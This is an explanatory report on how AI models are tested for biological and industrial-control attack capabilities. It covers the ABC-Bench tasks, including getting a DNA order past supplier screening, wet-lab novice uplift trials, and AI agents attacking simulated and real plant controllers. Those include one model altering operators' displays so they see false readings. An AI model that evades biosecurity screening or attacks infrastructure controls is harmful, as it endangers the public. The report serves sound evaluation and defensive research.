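A model with software tools can do parts of a biologist's job instead of just describing them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three tasks. The model has to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks, and program a laboratory robot to join fragments. The tasks correspond to some, but not all, of the steps in one possible route to a dangerous sequence.

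The agent gets a command line, programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. A program then checks its work and gives partial credit. On the robot task, for example, the program checks whether the code runs in a simulator, uses the right amounts of liquid and carries out the steps correctly. Each model attempted each task ten times.

Liu and colleagues paid biologists to do the same work without AI. Each needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and worked 175 hours in total. The table gives average scores for the biologists and four of the eight models.

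| Who did the task | Fragment design | Getting past screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 33% (12 people) | 22% (13 people) | 20% (9 people) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, but refused over half | Refused every time | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused every time | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |

The models did best on tasks with published instructions. No procedure had been published for getting past the screening, and the models scored lower on that task. Every model that attempted a task still beat the median biologist.

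The measured gap between models and biologists is probably too large. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they turned each task into a programming problem, whereas a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. Several biologists lost marks for faulty code. The results show only that models are better than these biologists at solving biology problems by writing code.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a standard commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, ran the code it wrote, and passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better here than in the simulator, possibly because it hadn't always checked its work in the simulator.

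SecureBio used ABC-Bench in both of its 2026 assessments. GPT-5.5 at least matched GPT-5.4 on every task but did not set a new high score on any. It fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the screening task, though it often still submitted a partly correct answer. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task outright. The version without trained refusals got the highest score so far, usually by finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the ordinary version would not have measured this ability.

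SecureBio has two more sets of agent tasks. ABLE tests whether an agent can design proteins with specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on every ABLE task it did not refuse. In ReproBAIT, the agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and must rebuild it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions achieved 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

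ReproBAIT addresses a gap that Righetti, Lukosiute and Black had identified in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. They found that developers mostly test whether general models give dangerous information or operate biological tools, and don't seem to check systematically whether the models can modify such tools or build new ones. They also cite an estimate that developers of specialised biological models safety-tested fewer than 2.5% of releases.

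### Ruling danger out and showing that it exists

Most of these tests are better at ruling danger out than at showing it exists. A model that clearly lacks a skill an attacker needs can't supply that part of the attack, but even if the model has the skill, the attacker may still fail for many other reasons. *Biorisk gym* calls the VCT and similar question sets "rule-out" tests for this reason. It says testers can confidently describe a model that fails these tests as not dangerous, but that is only true if the testers tried hard enough to draw out its ability and the model didn't fail because it refused to answer.

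A high score is hard to interpret because a question set measures the model's skill at one step and can't show how likely an attacker was to complete that step without the model. Suppose that a project has five independent steps and that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the total rises only to about 6%. But if the attacker had just a 5% chance at that step without the model, the same help raises the total from about 0.3% to 6%, an 18-fold increase.

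To show that a model is dangerous, a test has to measure whether people get further with the model's help. Such tests are slower than question sets, and their results can contradict them. In one trial in a physical laboratory, novices with AI models did not do significantly better than those without. Mueller and Donoughe consider it an open question how test scores translate into real-world risk.

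Developers have mostly taken precautions before having proof that their models are dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened theirs in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, it had called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

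Other developers set similar thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* rates a model with extra biological training as High risk but below Critical. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level, although the model reached the earlier alert threshold, according to *BioTIER* (2026). These decisions require judgement because no single score marks the boundary. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what result would have changed its conclusion.

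Once every leading model passes a rule-out test, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out any danger. Cai said in December 2025 that many biological tests had more or less reached this point. In November 2026 the five best models in *Beam Model Technical Report* scored within one percentage point of each other on one of SecureBio's question sets. Models can still score higher on the VCT, but testers learn little from comparing them with virologists now that the leading models beat all the virologists. SecureBio is preparing a successor, VCT-2.

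### Marking a model that knows more than the experts

Harder questions will help only for a while, because someone has to know the answers. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe, SecureBio's departing head of AI, explains that the field has built its tests from pieces of expert knowledge. One scientist writes a question and, ideally, others check it. Once a model is better than all of them, they can't produce a reliable answer key, and the model may lose marks for correct answers when the key is wrong.

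Expert graders have the same problem with long reports. A mark of 3 out of 10 for feasibility is convincing as long as the graders know more than the model. If they knew less, they could give a low mark to a workable plan because they didn't understand why it would work. This already matters for some tasks, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological work. However, graders found failures of judgement in Mythos 5.2, which suggests that it has not overtaken them in every respect.

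As a solution, Donoughe proposes tasks that people can't do but can check. A model could predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done, and a laboratory could then run the experiment to check the prediction. No expert needs to know the answer in advance, and biology has an almost unlimited supply of such questions. SecureBio is investing in this approach and reports promising early results.

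The elicitation problem remains even when a task has an objective score. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined a task in which models and people design RNA sequences. People had two to three hours. The model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which the review priced at $50. The review estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the comparison may have understated the model's ability.

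Checking predictions also works only for claims that an experiment can settle soon. It can't assess new theories, choices of research direction or judgements about what matters, and Donoughe notes that the most consequential science depends on these. Their value may take years to become clear, while a laboratory may have only a week to test a model before its release.

Some biologists doubt that a model could ever overtake them, because much of their skill lies in their hands or in intuition that they can't write down. Donoughe is sceptical of this argument, because SecureBio has found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it would be to put their knowledge into words. He still considers it an open question how much of their skill can't be written down, and a test on a computer can't measure that part.

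## What have trials in physical biology laboratories shown?

In a computer-based test, a model produces a plan that someone would still have to carry out in the laboratory. Much of that work takes tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, such as recognising healthy cells under a microscope. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) runs models' plans for assembling DNA through a simulator, but warns that the simulator can't capture every difference in materials, handling and growth. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model improves laboratory results.

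Most written tests assess the model without a user. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model answers questions written by experts, whereas a novice using a model has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. A wet-lab trial tests the person and the model together.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far. The trial tested whether AI models could help novices with the practical skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

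### How the trial worked

Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It enrolled 153 people, most of them undergraduates and about half from the biological sciences. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

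The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial, and the models had reduced safeguards. For the internet-only group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but couldn't post questions, send emails or message anyone for help.

Staff enforced the safety rules but taught no biology. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as many times as they liked during the 39 four-hour sessions.

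The first of the five tasks was pipetting, or measuring out tiny amounts of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a virus. In the last task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample.

All of these were proxy tasks. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, and the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease, and it carried a gene that makes cells glow green. Active Site also kept the tasks biologically separate. For example, staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not use the plasmids they had assembled. This made the trial safer, but participants never had to join the steps into one project, buy materials or set up a laboratory.

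Participants knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together. Staff then measured the results with instruments, for example by counting living cells and comparing the DNA sequence of each plasmid with the intended one. Active Site publicly registered its main measure before the trial began, so it could not choose a more favourable one later. After the trial, it lowered the pass mark for the virus task because staff had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target, but it did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a model.

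### What the novices achieved

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table shows the results for each task. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
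| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling plasmids | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05, and none of these results is below that threshold.

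The cell-growing task came closest to showing that models helped. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Active Site tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would show a difference by luck, so this is only moderate evidence of a benefit.

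There were also signs of partial progress. Active Site divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for every step except the last one in the plasmid task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. But the 22 steps are not independent evidence, because the same people went through them in order and anyone who got ahead early could stay ahead.

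Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that a person with AI help was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without it. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% chance that AI helped at all.

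The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, although fewer people in the group with AI models had completed them. The estimate is higher than the raw result because the Bayesian model takes into account the tasks on which that group did better. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

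### What four finishers against five can show

Active Site had expected many more people to complete the core tasks. It planned the trial assuming that about 19% would do so without a model and 40% with one. Outside forecasters also expected a clear benefit. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey's forecasts were 12% without a model and 27% with one.

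If 27% of the group with models had finished, that would have been about 21 people instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the large boost that many experts had feared.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller boost. With five finishers in the internet-only group, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 people with models had finished (P = 0.041, compared with P = 0.064 for 12). That would have meant a completion rate more than two and a half times that of the internet-only group. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

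Rare successes are even harder to rule out. If none of the 77 people who had AI models had finished, the 95% Wilson interval for their success rate would still have reached almost 5%. This matters for biological weapons because a single success among many attempts could cause a disaster.

The trial did establish how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A researcher who helped to run the trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that later trials can use this result as a baseline.

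### Poor advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the result is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery in *Tacit Knowledge*, because people learn all three by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even pipetting depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

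Some of the trial's findings support this view. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

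But novices learned more by themselves than Olvera's argument suggests. Over three-quarters of the internet-only group passed the pipetting test, typically within about eight attempts, and more than half learned to grow cells. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as protection. The trial can't settle this disagreement because it tested people on separate, harmless tasks and gave them a stocked laboratory.

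The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was a particular problem in the plasmid task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before they started the physical work. But according to the original records, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seem to have happened during the physical work.

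Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four chose the wrong assembly method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished.

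Poor planning therefore explains about 60% of the failures that had looked like clumsy bench work. The 41% figure may overstate how well an average novice would do with good advice, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan.

Laboratory automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some equipment failures. The AutoDNA researchers did not measure how much the system would help a novice, so nobody yet knows how much automation would change the result of Active Site's trial.

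### How other uplift studies compare

AI helps novices much more when they work only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without LLMs to over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer.

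Models helped novices with short problems on a computer, most of all with designing DNA fragments, where novices averaged 0.778 out of 1 with a model and 0.167 without. They did not improve scores on long written virology tasks, also done on a computer. Novices with models scored slightly lower on these, at 0.534 compared with 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance.

Earlier planning studies had found little benefit from AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet. They also describe a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. These studies used older models and different tasks, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2026 studies. Chan and colleagues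 recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

The closest comparison to Active Site's trial is a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which announced its project with OpenAI in 2024. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted another proxy task, making bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Scientists checked the product with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

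The pilot found some signs that the model helped, but no statistically significant effect. With only ten people, it was very unlikely to find one. If the groups had five people each, even four successes with the model and one without it would not have been significant. The pilot was more useful as practice in running such studies, which its organisers reported can take months to plan and carry out.

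### The missing trials of experts

Novices are the easiest people to study but may not be the most dangerous users. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions, recognise bad answers and act on good ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university-level biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new skills.

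A literature search in May 2026 found no wet-lab trial of experts, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The September review by Chan and colleagues does not mention one, but it describes junior researchers who edited genes successfully with CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments. This shows that trained people can put a model's advice into practice, but not how much the advice improves their results.

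In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience did not change how much the models helped with growing cells. But nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial could not have shown how a model affects someone with years of training.

METR explains why trials of experts are harder to run than trials of novices. Skilled teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research that could also help an attacker needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, so in a trial of only 20 experts, one group could easily end up with most of the experienced virologists by chance. Testing each person both with and without a model would reduce this problem, but researchers would need two different, equally difficult tasks so that practice on the first did not reveal how to do the second.

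### Why the results arrive late

Active Site's trial needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four standard containment levels, with separate work areas for the two groups. It also needed cell counters, DNA sequencing and enough chemicals for unlimited attempts. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours that staff had to schedule and supervise.

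An ethics board approved the trial's plan, and participants could withdraw without losing pay for the time they had worked. The trial also had a biosafety committee. A separate advisory board, which included experts in virology and national security, considered whether publishing the results could cause harm before authorising publication. Two funders each had a representative on this advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

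According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can manage such a complicated operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

Developers release models much faster than this. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. GPT-5 reached participants in the fifth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. A trial like this can't fit into the four business days that SecureBio had to test Astra before its release.

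The delay may matter a great deal, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also give better answers to badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift, which seems reasonable for the plasmid task, where poor advice held many people back. It is less clear that better answers would help someone whose cells keep dying because of poor technique.

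Studying old conversations like this is a cheap way to update a trial, but it can't show whether people would follow the better advice successfully. METR proposes running new trials about every six months and using them to check whether the faster computer tests still predict what people can do. If governments needed constant evidence, researchers could run a permanent trial, recruiting participants continuously and giving them new models as they came out. Adding a model to an existing trial costs relatively little, because most of the money goes on recruiting people and setting up the laboratory. Developers could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

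Trials every six months would still leave a gap. METR thinks this may be tolerable if the risk is low and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later. Tightening them later would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. METR therefore wants developers to build safeguards and practise using them before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

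Faster trials would also be more useful if governments and developers agreed beforehand on which results should trigger action. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, considers uplift studies far more informative than ordinary benchmarks, but reports that experts worry the field has produced many measurements without deciding how much risk is acceptable. For example, if a new trial found that models raised the completion rate from 7% to 15%, there would be no agreed rule for whether a developer should restrict them.

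## How are attacks on power, water and industrial systems tested?

Nobody would let an AI model attack a working power station, so testers build an imitation plant in software, hardware, or a mixture of the two. Active Site's novices likewise worked with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

The imitation plant has to reproduce the real plant's control equipment, called operational technology (OT). The basic device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. Supervisory software called SCADA gathers readings from many controllers, shows them on control-room screens, and sends operators' commands back to the controllers.

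Control systems usually contain old components designed without cybersecurity in mind, according to *PACiFiC*, a project page from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The devices also use industrial protocols, some of which do not check who is sending a command. An intruder who reaches such a device can send it a valid command without finding a flaw in its software.

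Mistakes and attacks can break machinery, which is harder to fix than an office server that can be restored from a backup. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who changed valve settings at an Israeli food producer and destroyed the compressors of its refrigeration system. The repair took engineers most of a week, and they had to rework the whole system because the replacements did not match the originals.

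A plant that supplies water or electricity can't shut down for a test, and testing it while it runs is risky. Industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack can halt operations, according to a Turkish news report, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*.

### Why a valid command may do no damage

The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery. Help Net Security argues that attackers mainly lack engineering knowledge. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but the food plant's attacker also had to know which settings would destroy the compressors.

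ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was written without that knowledge. Its component for spreading on USB drives worked, but the function meant to interfere with water treatment only added text to a file. A programming error would have made the malware delete itself before it got that far. By contrast, the people who wrote fast16, sabotage software with parts dating from 2005, knew enough about nuclear weapon design to corrupt particular engineering simulations, without tampering with physical equipment.

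*PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real controllers, starts from the problem that even the right command may have no lasting effect. According to the paper, the command may change something that doesn't matter to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite the change, or the change may be too small or brief to sustain a dangerous condition.

Suppose a tank has room for another 2,000 litres and its inlet valve lets in 10 litres a second. If an intruder orders the valve to open and the controller's program closes it a tenth of a second later, one extra litre enters the tank. To make the tank overflow, the intruder would have to keep the valve open for 200 seconds without an operator or a safety device intervening. A test that checked only whether the controller accepted the order would count both cases as successes.

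Capture-the-flag exercises also don't show whether an agent can cause a physical effect, because it only has to retrieve a flag. The industrial security company Dragos ran one for operational technology (OT) in 2025, and Alias Robotics entered an AI agent against human experts. The contest used industrial protocols and controllers from several makers, so it could test whether an agent understood them. Ghanem said an OT range would need to imitate the controller itself, so that testers could see whether the model had affected it.

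### The "Cooling Tower" range

UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial site. Part of the attack runs through ordinary office computer systems, which makes failures hard to interpret. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model got stuck in the office sections and could not finish. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT), the systems that control industrial equipment.

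A test built as a chain of steps can't measure the skills needed for steps the model never reaches. Testers could address this by starting some attempts inside the control network and scoring them separately, much as AISI plans to use two starting points on Zero Energy.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The result shows that the model can finish the range, but ten attempts are too few to give a good estimate of how often.

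AISI did not describe the route the model took. The newer version must have got through the office-computing sections that stopped its predecessor, and it then had enough OT skill to complete the rest. The earlier version may have had that skill too, so the improvement AISI measured could have come entirely from better ordinary hacking.

Like AISI's corporate range of the same period, "Cooling Tower" had no active defenders. In a real plant, operators might notice a strange reading and take over by hand. No result on "Cooling Tower" after the May one seems to be public. The May result probably understates what models can now do there, since OpenAI's newest models have beaten the much harder Zero Energy.

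### Simulated, hybrid and physical plants

Testers can simulate the whole plant in software, connect real controllers to a simulated process, or use real machinery throughout. The second arrangement, which *PLCBench* uses, is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. A computer calculates how a tank or turbine would respond to each of the controller's commands and sends back the matching sensor readings, so the controller reacts as it would in a plant.

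Each step towards real equipment removes a source of error but makes the test harder to repeat. The table ranks costs instead of giving figures because costs depend heavily on the size of the plant.

| Facility | Fidelity | Cost | Repeatability | AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Includes only the behaviour its builders programmed | Lowest | High: testers can reset it and run many copies at once | AISI's "Cooling Tower"; Frenos's attack-planning study |
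| Real controllers, simulated process | Real device behaviour, but the physics is only as good as the model of the process | Middle | Moderate: each controller handles one attempt at a time, and an attempt may damage it | *PLCBench* |
| Physical test bed | Closest to a working plant, though usually smaller | Highest | Low: staff must reset machinery and replace what breaks | Booz Allen's imitation factory; PNNL's model water plant |

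A facility can also mix these approaches. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes a platform that can imitate a device in software and later swap in the real one. A laboratory could then run hundreds of attempts in simulation and repeat the most worrying ones on hardware.

Exercises for people can use large, realistic ranges. For NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise, the training organisation SANS prepared a power-generation system with close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines. Sixteen teams had to keep the power on while others attacked, and could see turbines slow and circuit breakers open, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. The exercise did not evaluate AI, but it had the active defenders that "Cooling Tower" lacked.

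In one of the cheaper kinds of test, the security company Frenos mainly measured whether ten models could plan attacks on water, power and other industrial systems. Its 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

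Yeniçağ gives a much lower figure from the same study, reporting that the three best models achieved full success 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Frenos found that models sometimes left out a critical step or assumed access they didn't have, which may account for much of the gap. An attacker would discover such an omission only by trying the plan. Frenos also gave the models information about the targets, and said the study did not show that the models could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

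### AI models on real equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells OT security services, published a much more realistic test in October 2026. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Models reached all eight attack goals the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

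The testers gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general direction, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on operational technology. In one run, the models went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's safety zones and movement limits, and moved it.

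The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to alter the operators' display but changed the wrong version. When the screens didn't change, it worked out which version the control room was using and altered that instead. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An attacker in that position could send commands to the machinery while showing the operators false readings, so nobody would know to intervene.

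Some defences worked, at least for a time. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models did in one run what would normally take several specialists days of work.

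Booz Allen required human approval before a model exploited a flaw or caused a physical effect. This protected people and equipment, but the test therefore doesn't show what the models would have done unsupervised. The company called the findings preliminary and withheld the names of the two models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), so other laboratories can't check the result on the same models. The models reached all eight goals, but the test doesn't show how reliably they would do so again.

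Forescout, another security company, set a narrower but technically harder task. Its researchers had already written an exploit for one PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the device but failed to gain control of it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after eight hours in total, with researchers steering it away from dead ends, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Once it had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes.

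The two companies' results are compatible because their models faced different tasks. Booz Allen's models could mostly use commands that the devices were built to accept, while Forescout's had to make a controller run code that its manufacturer never intended. Forescout's task required expert help, and the final stage alone cost more than $500 in model use, according to Forescout.

When Claude tried to extend its exploit, it left the controller permanently unusable. Damage like this makes it harder to repeat an attack enough times to measure a success rate. AISI typically makes ten attempts on a range and can reset the software between them. A laboratory using real controllers might need identical spares, and it would have to check that earlier attempts had not subtly changed a device.

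### Rebuilding an attack on a model water plant

PNNL has tested Claude on one of the platforms it runs for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. The test was meant to help defenders, who often receive only a written description of a past attack and have to rebuild it to check whether new protections would stop it. Rebuilding an attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

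PNNL's researchers built an agent called ALOHA to test such attacks. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA generates the steps, runs them against an isolated copy of the target and repairs its own errors. The defender then improves the protections and runs the attack again. In a test on a model water treatment plant, ALOHA carried out an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours.

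The three hours are being compared with PNNL's estimate of several weeks for this kind of work, not with the time a human team took to do the same job. The researchers had also given the agent ready-made hacking tools. The test is therefore better evidence of how much time a model can save a skilled defender than of whether it could design an attack on a water plant.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* highlights one moment from the summer 2025 test of Claude Sonnet 4, when a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed and the model chose a different known method. This was resourceful, but it was ordinary computer hacking, so it does not show whether Claude understood how to disrupt water treatment.

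PNNL has other physical models, including a miniature hydropower dam with a turbine, a spillway and locks. PNNL (2024) describes exercises in which one group attacks a fictional facility and another defends it. These exercises train people, but the same equipment could be used to evaluate AI.

### What plant engineers contribute

Security specialists can build the network and judge whether a model has broken into it, but someone who knows the process has to decide what would count as harm. In the tank example, an engineer would know how high the water could safely rise, which alarms would sound first, and whether an operator would have time to close a valve by hand. Engineers can also set limits that keep a test from wrecking the equipment.

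The Cybercore Integration Center at Idaho National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, brings control and systems engineers together with cybersecurity analysts, according to the laboratory's *OT Cybersecurity Capabilities Catalog* (2024). AI developers are unlikely to have such teams or equipment of their own. Anthropic said that neither it nor PNNL could have run the water-plant experiment alone, because Anthropic had the model and PNNL had the plant and the expertise.

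It is still unclear whether a model can replace the engineer on an attacker's side. There is some evidence that models' abilities go beyond network hacking. In Booz Allen's test, one model identified a device that trips circuit breakers during electrical faults, marked it as critical to safety, and worked out how an attacker might gain influence over it. But the company's robotic-arm test ended with a controlled movement and did not require the model to find a setting that would ruin a production process.

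In a real intrusion in Mexico, an attacker who broke into several government organisations used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to search their networks. The AI identified a water-management interface as a possible route to operational technology (OT). Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, according to Help Net Security. The AI reduced the skill needed to find a promising target, but the case doesn't show that it could have supplied the engineering knowledge needed to attack it.

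Researchers could address this more directly with an uplift study that gives experienced hackers with no plant background a simulated process and compares those who have an AI model with those who do not. None of the tests by AISI, Booz Allen, Forescout, Frenos or PNNL made that comparison.

### Benchmarks for national infrastructure

Several public projects on AI and infrastructure study what could go wrong when utilities use AI themselves, rather than attacks on utilities. For example, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that a model of an industrial process may become less accurate over time, and that AI may lead staff to bypass safety procedures.

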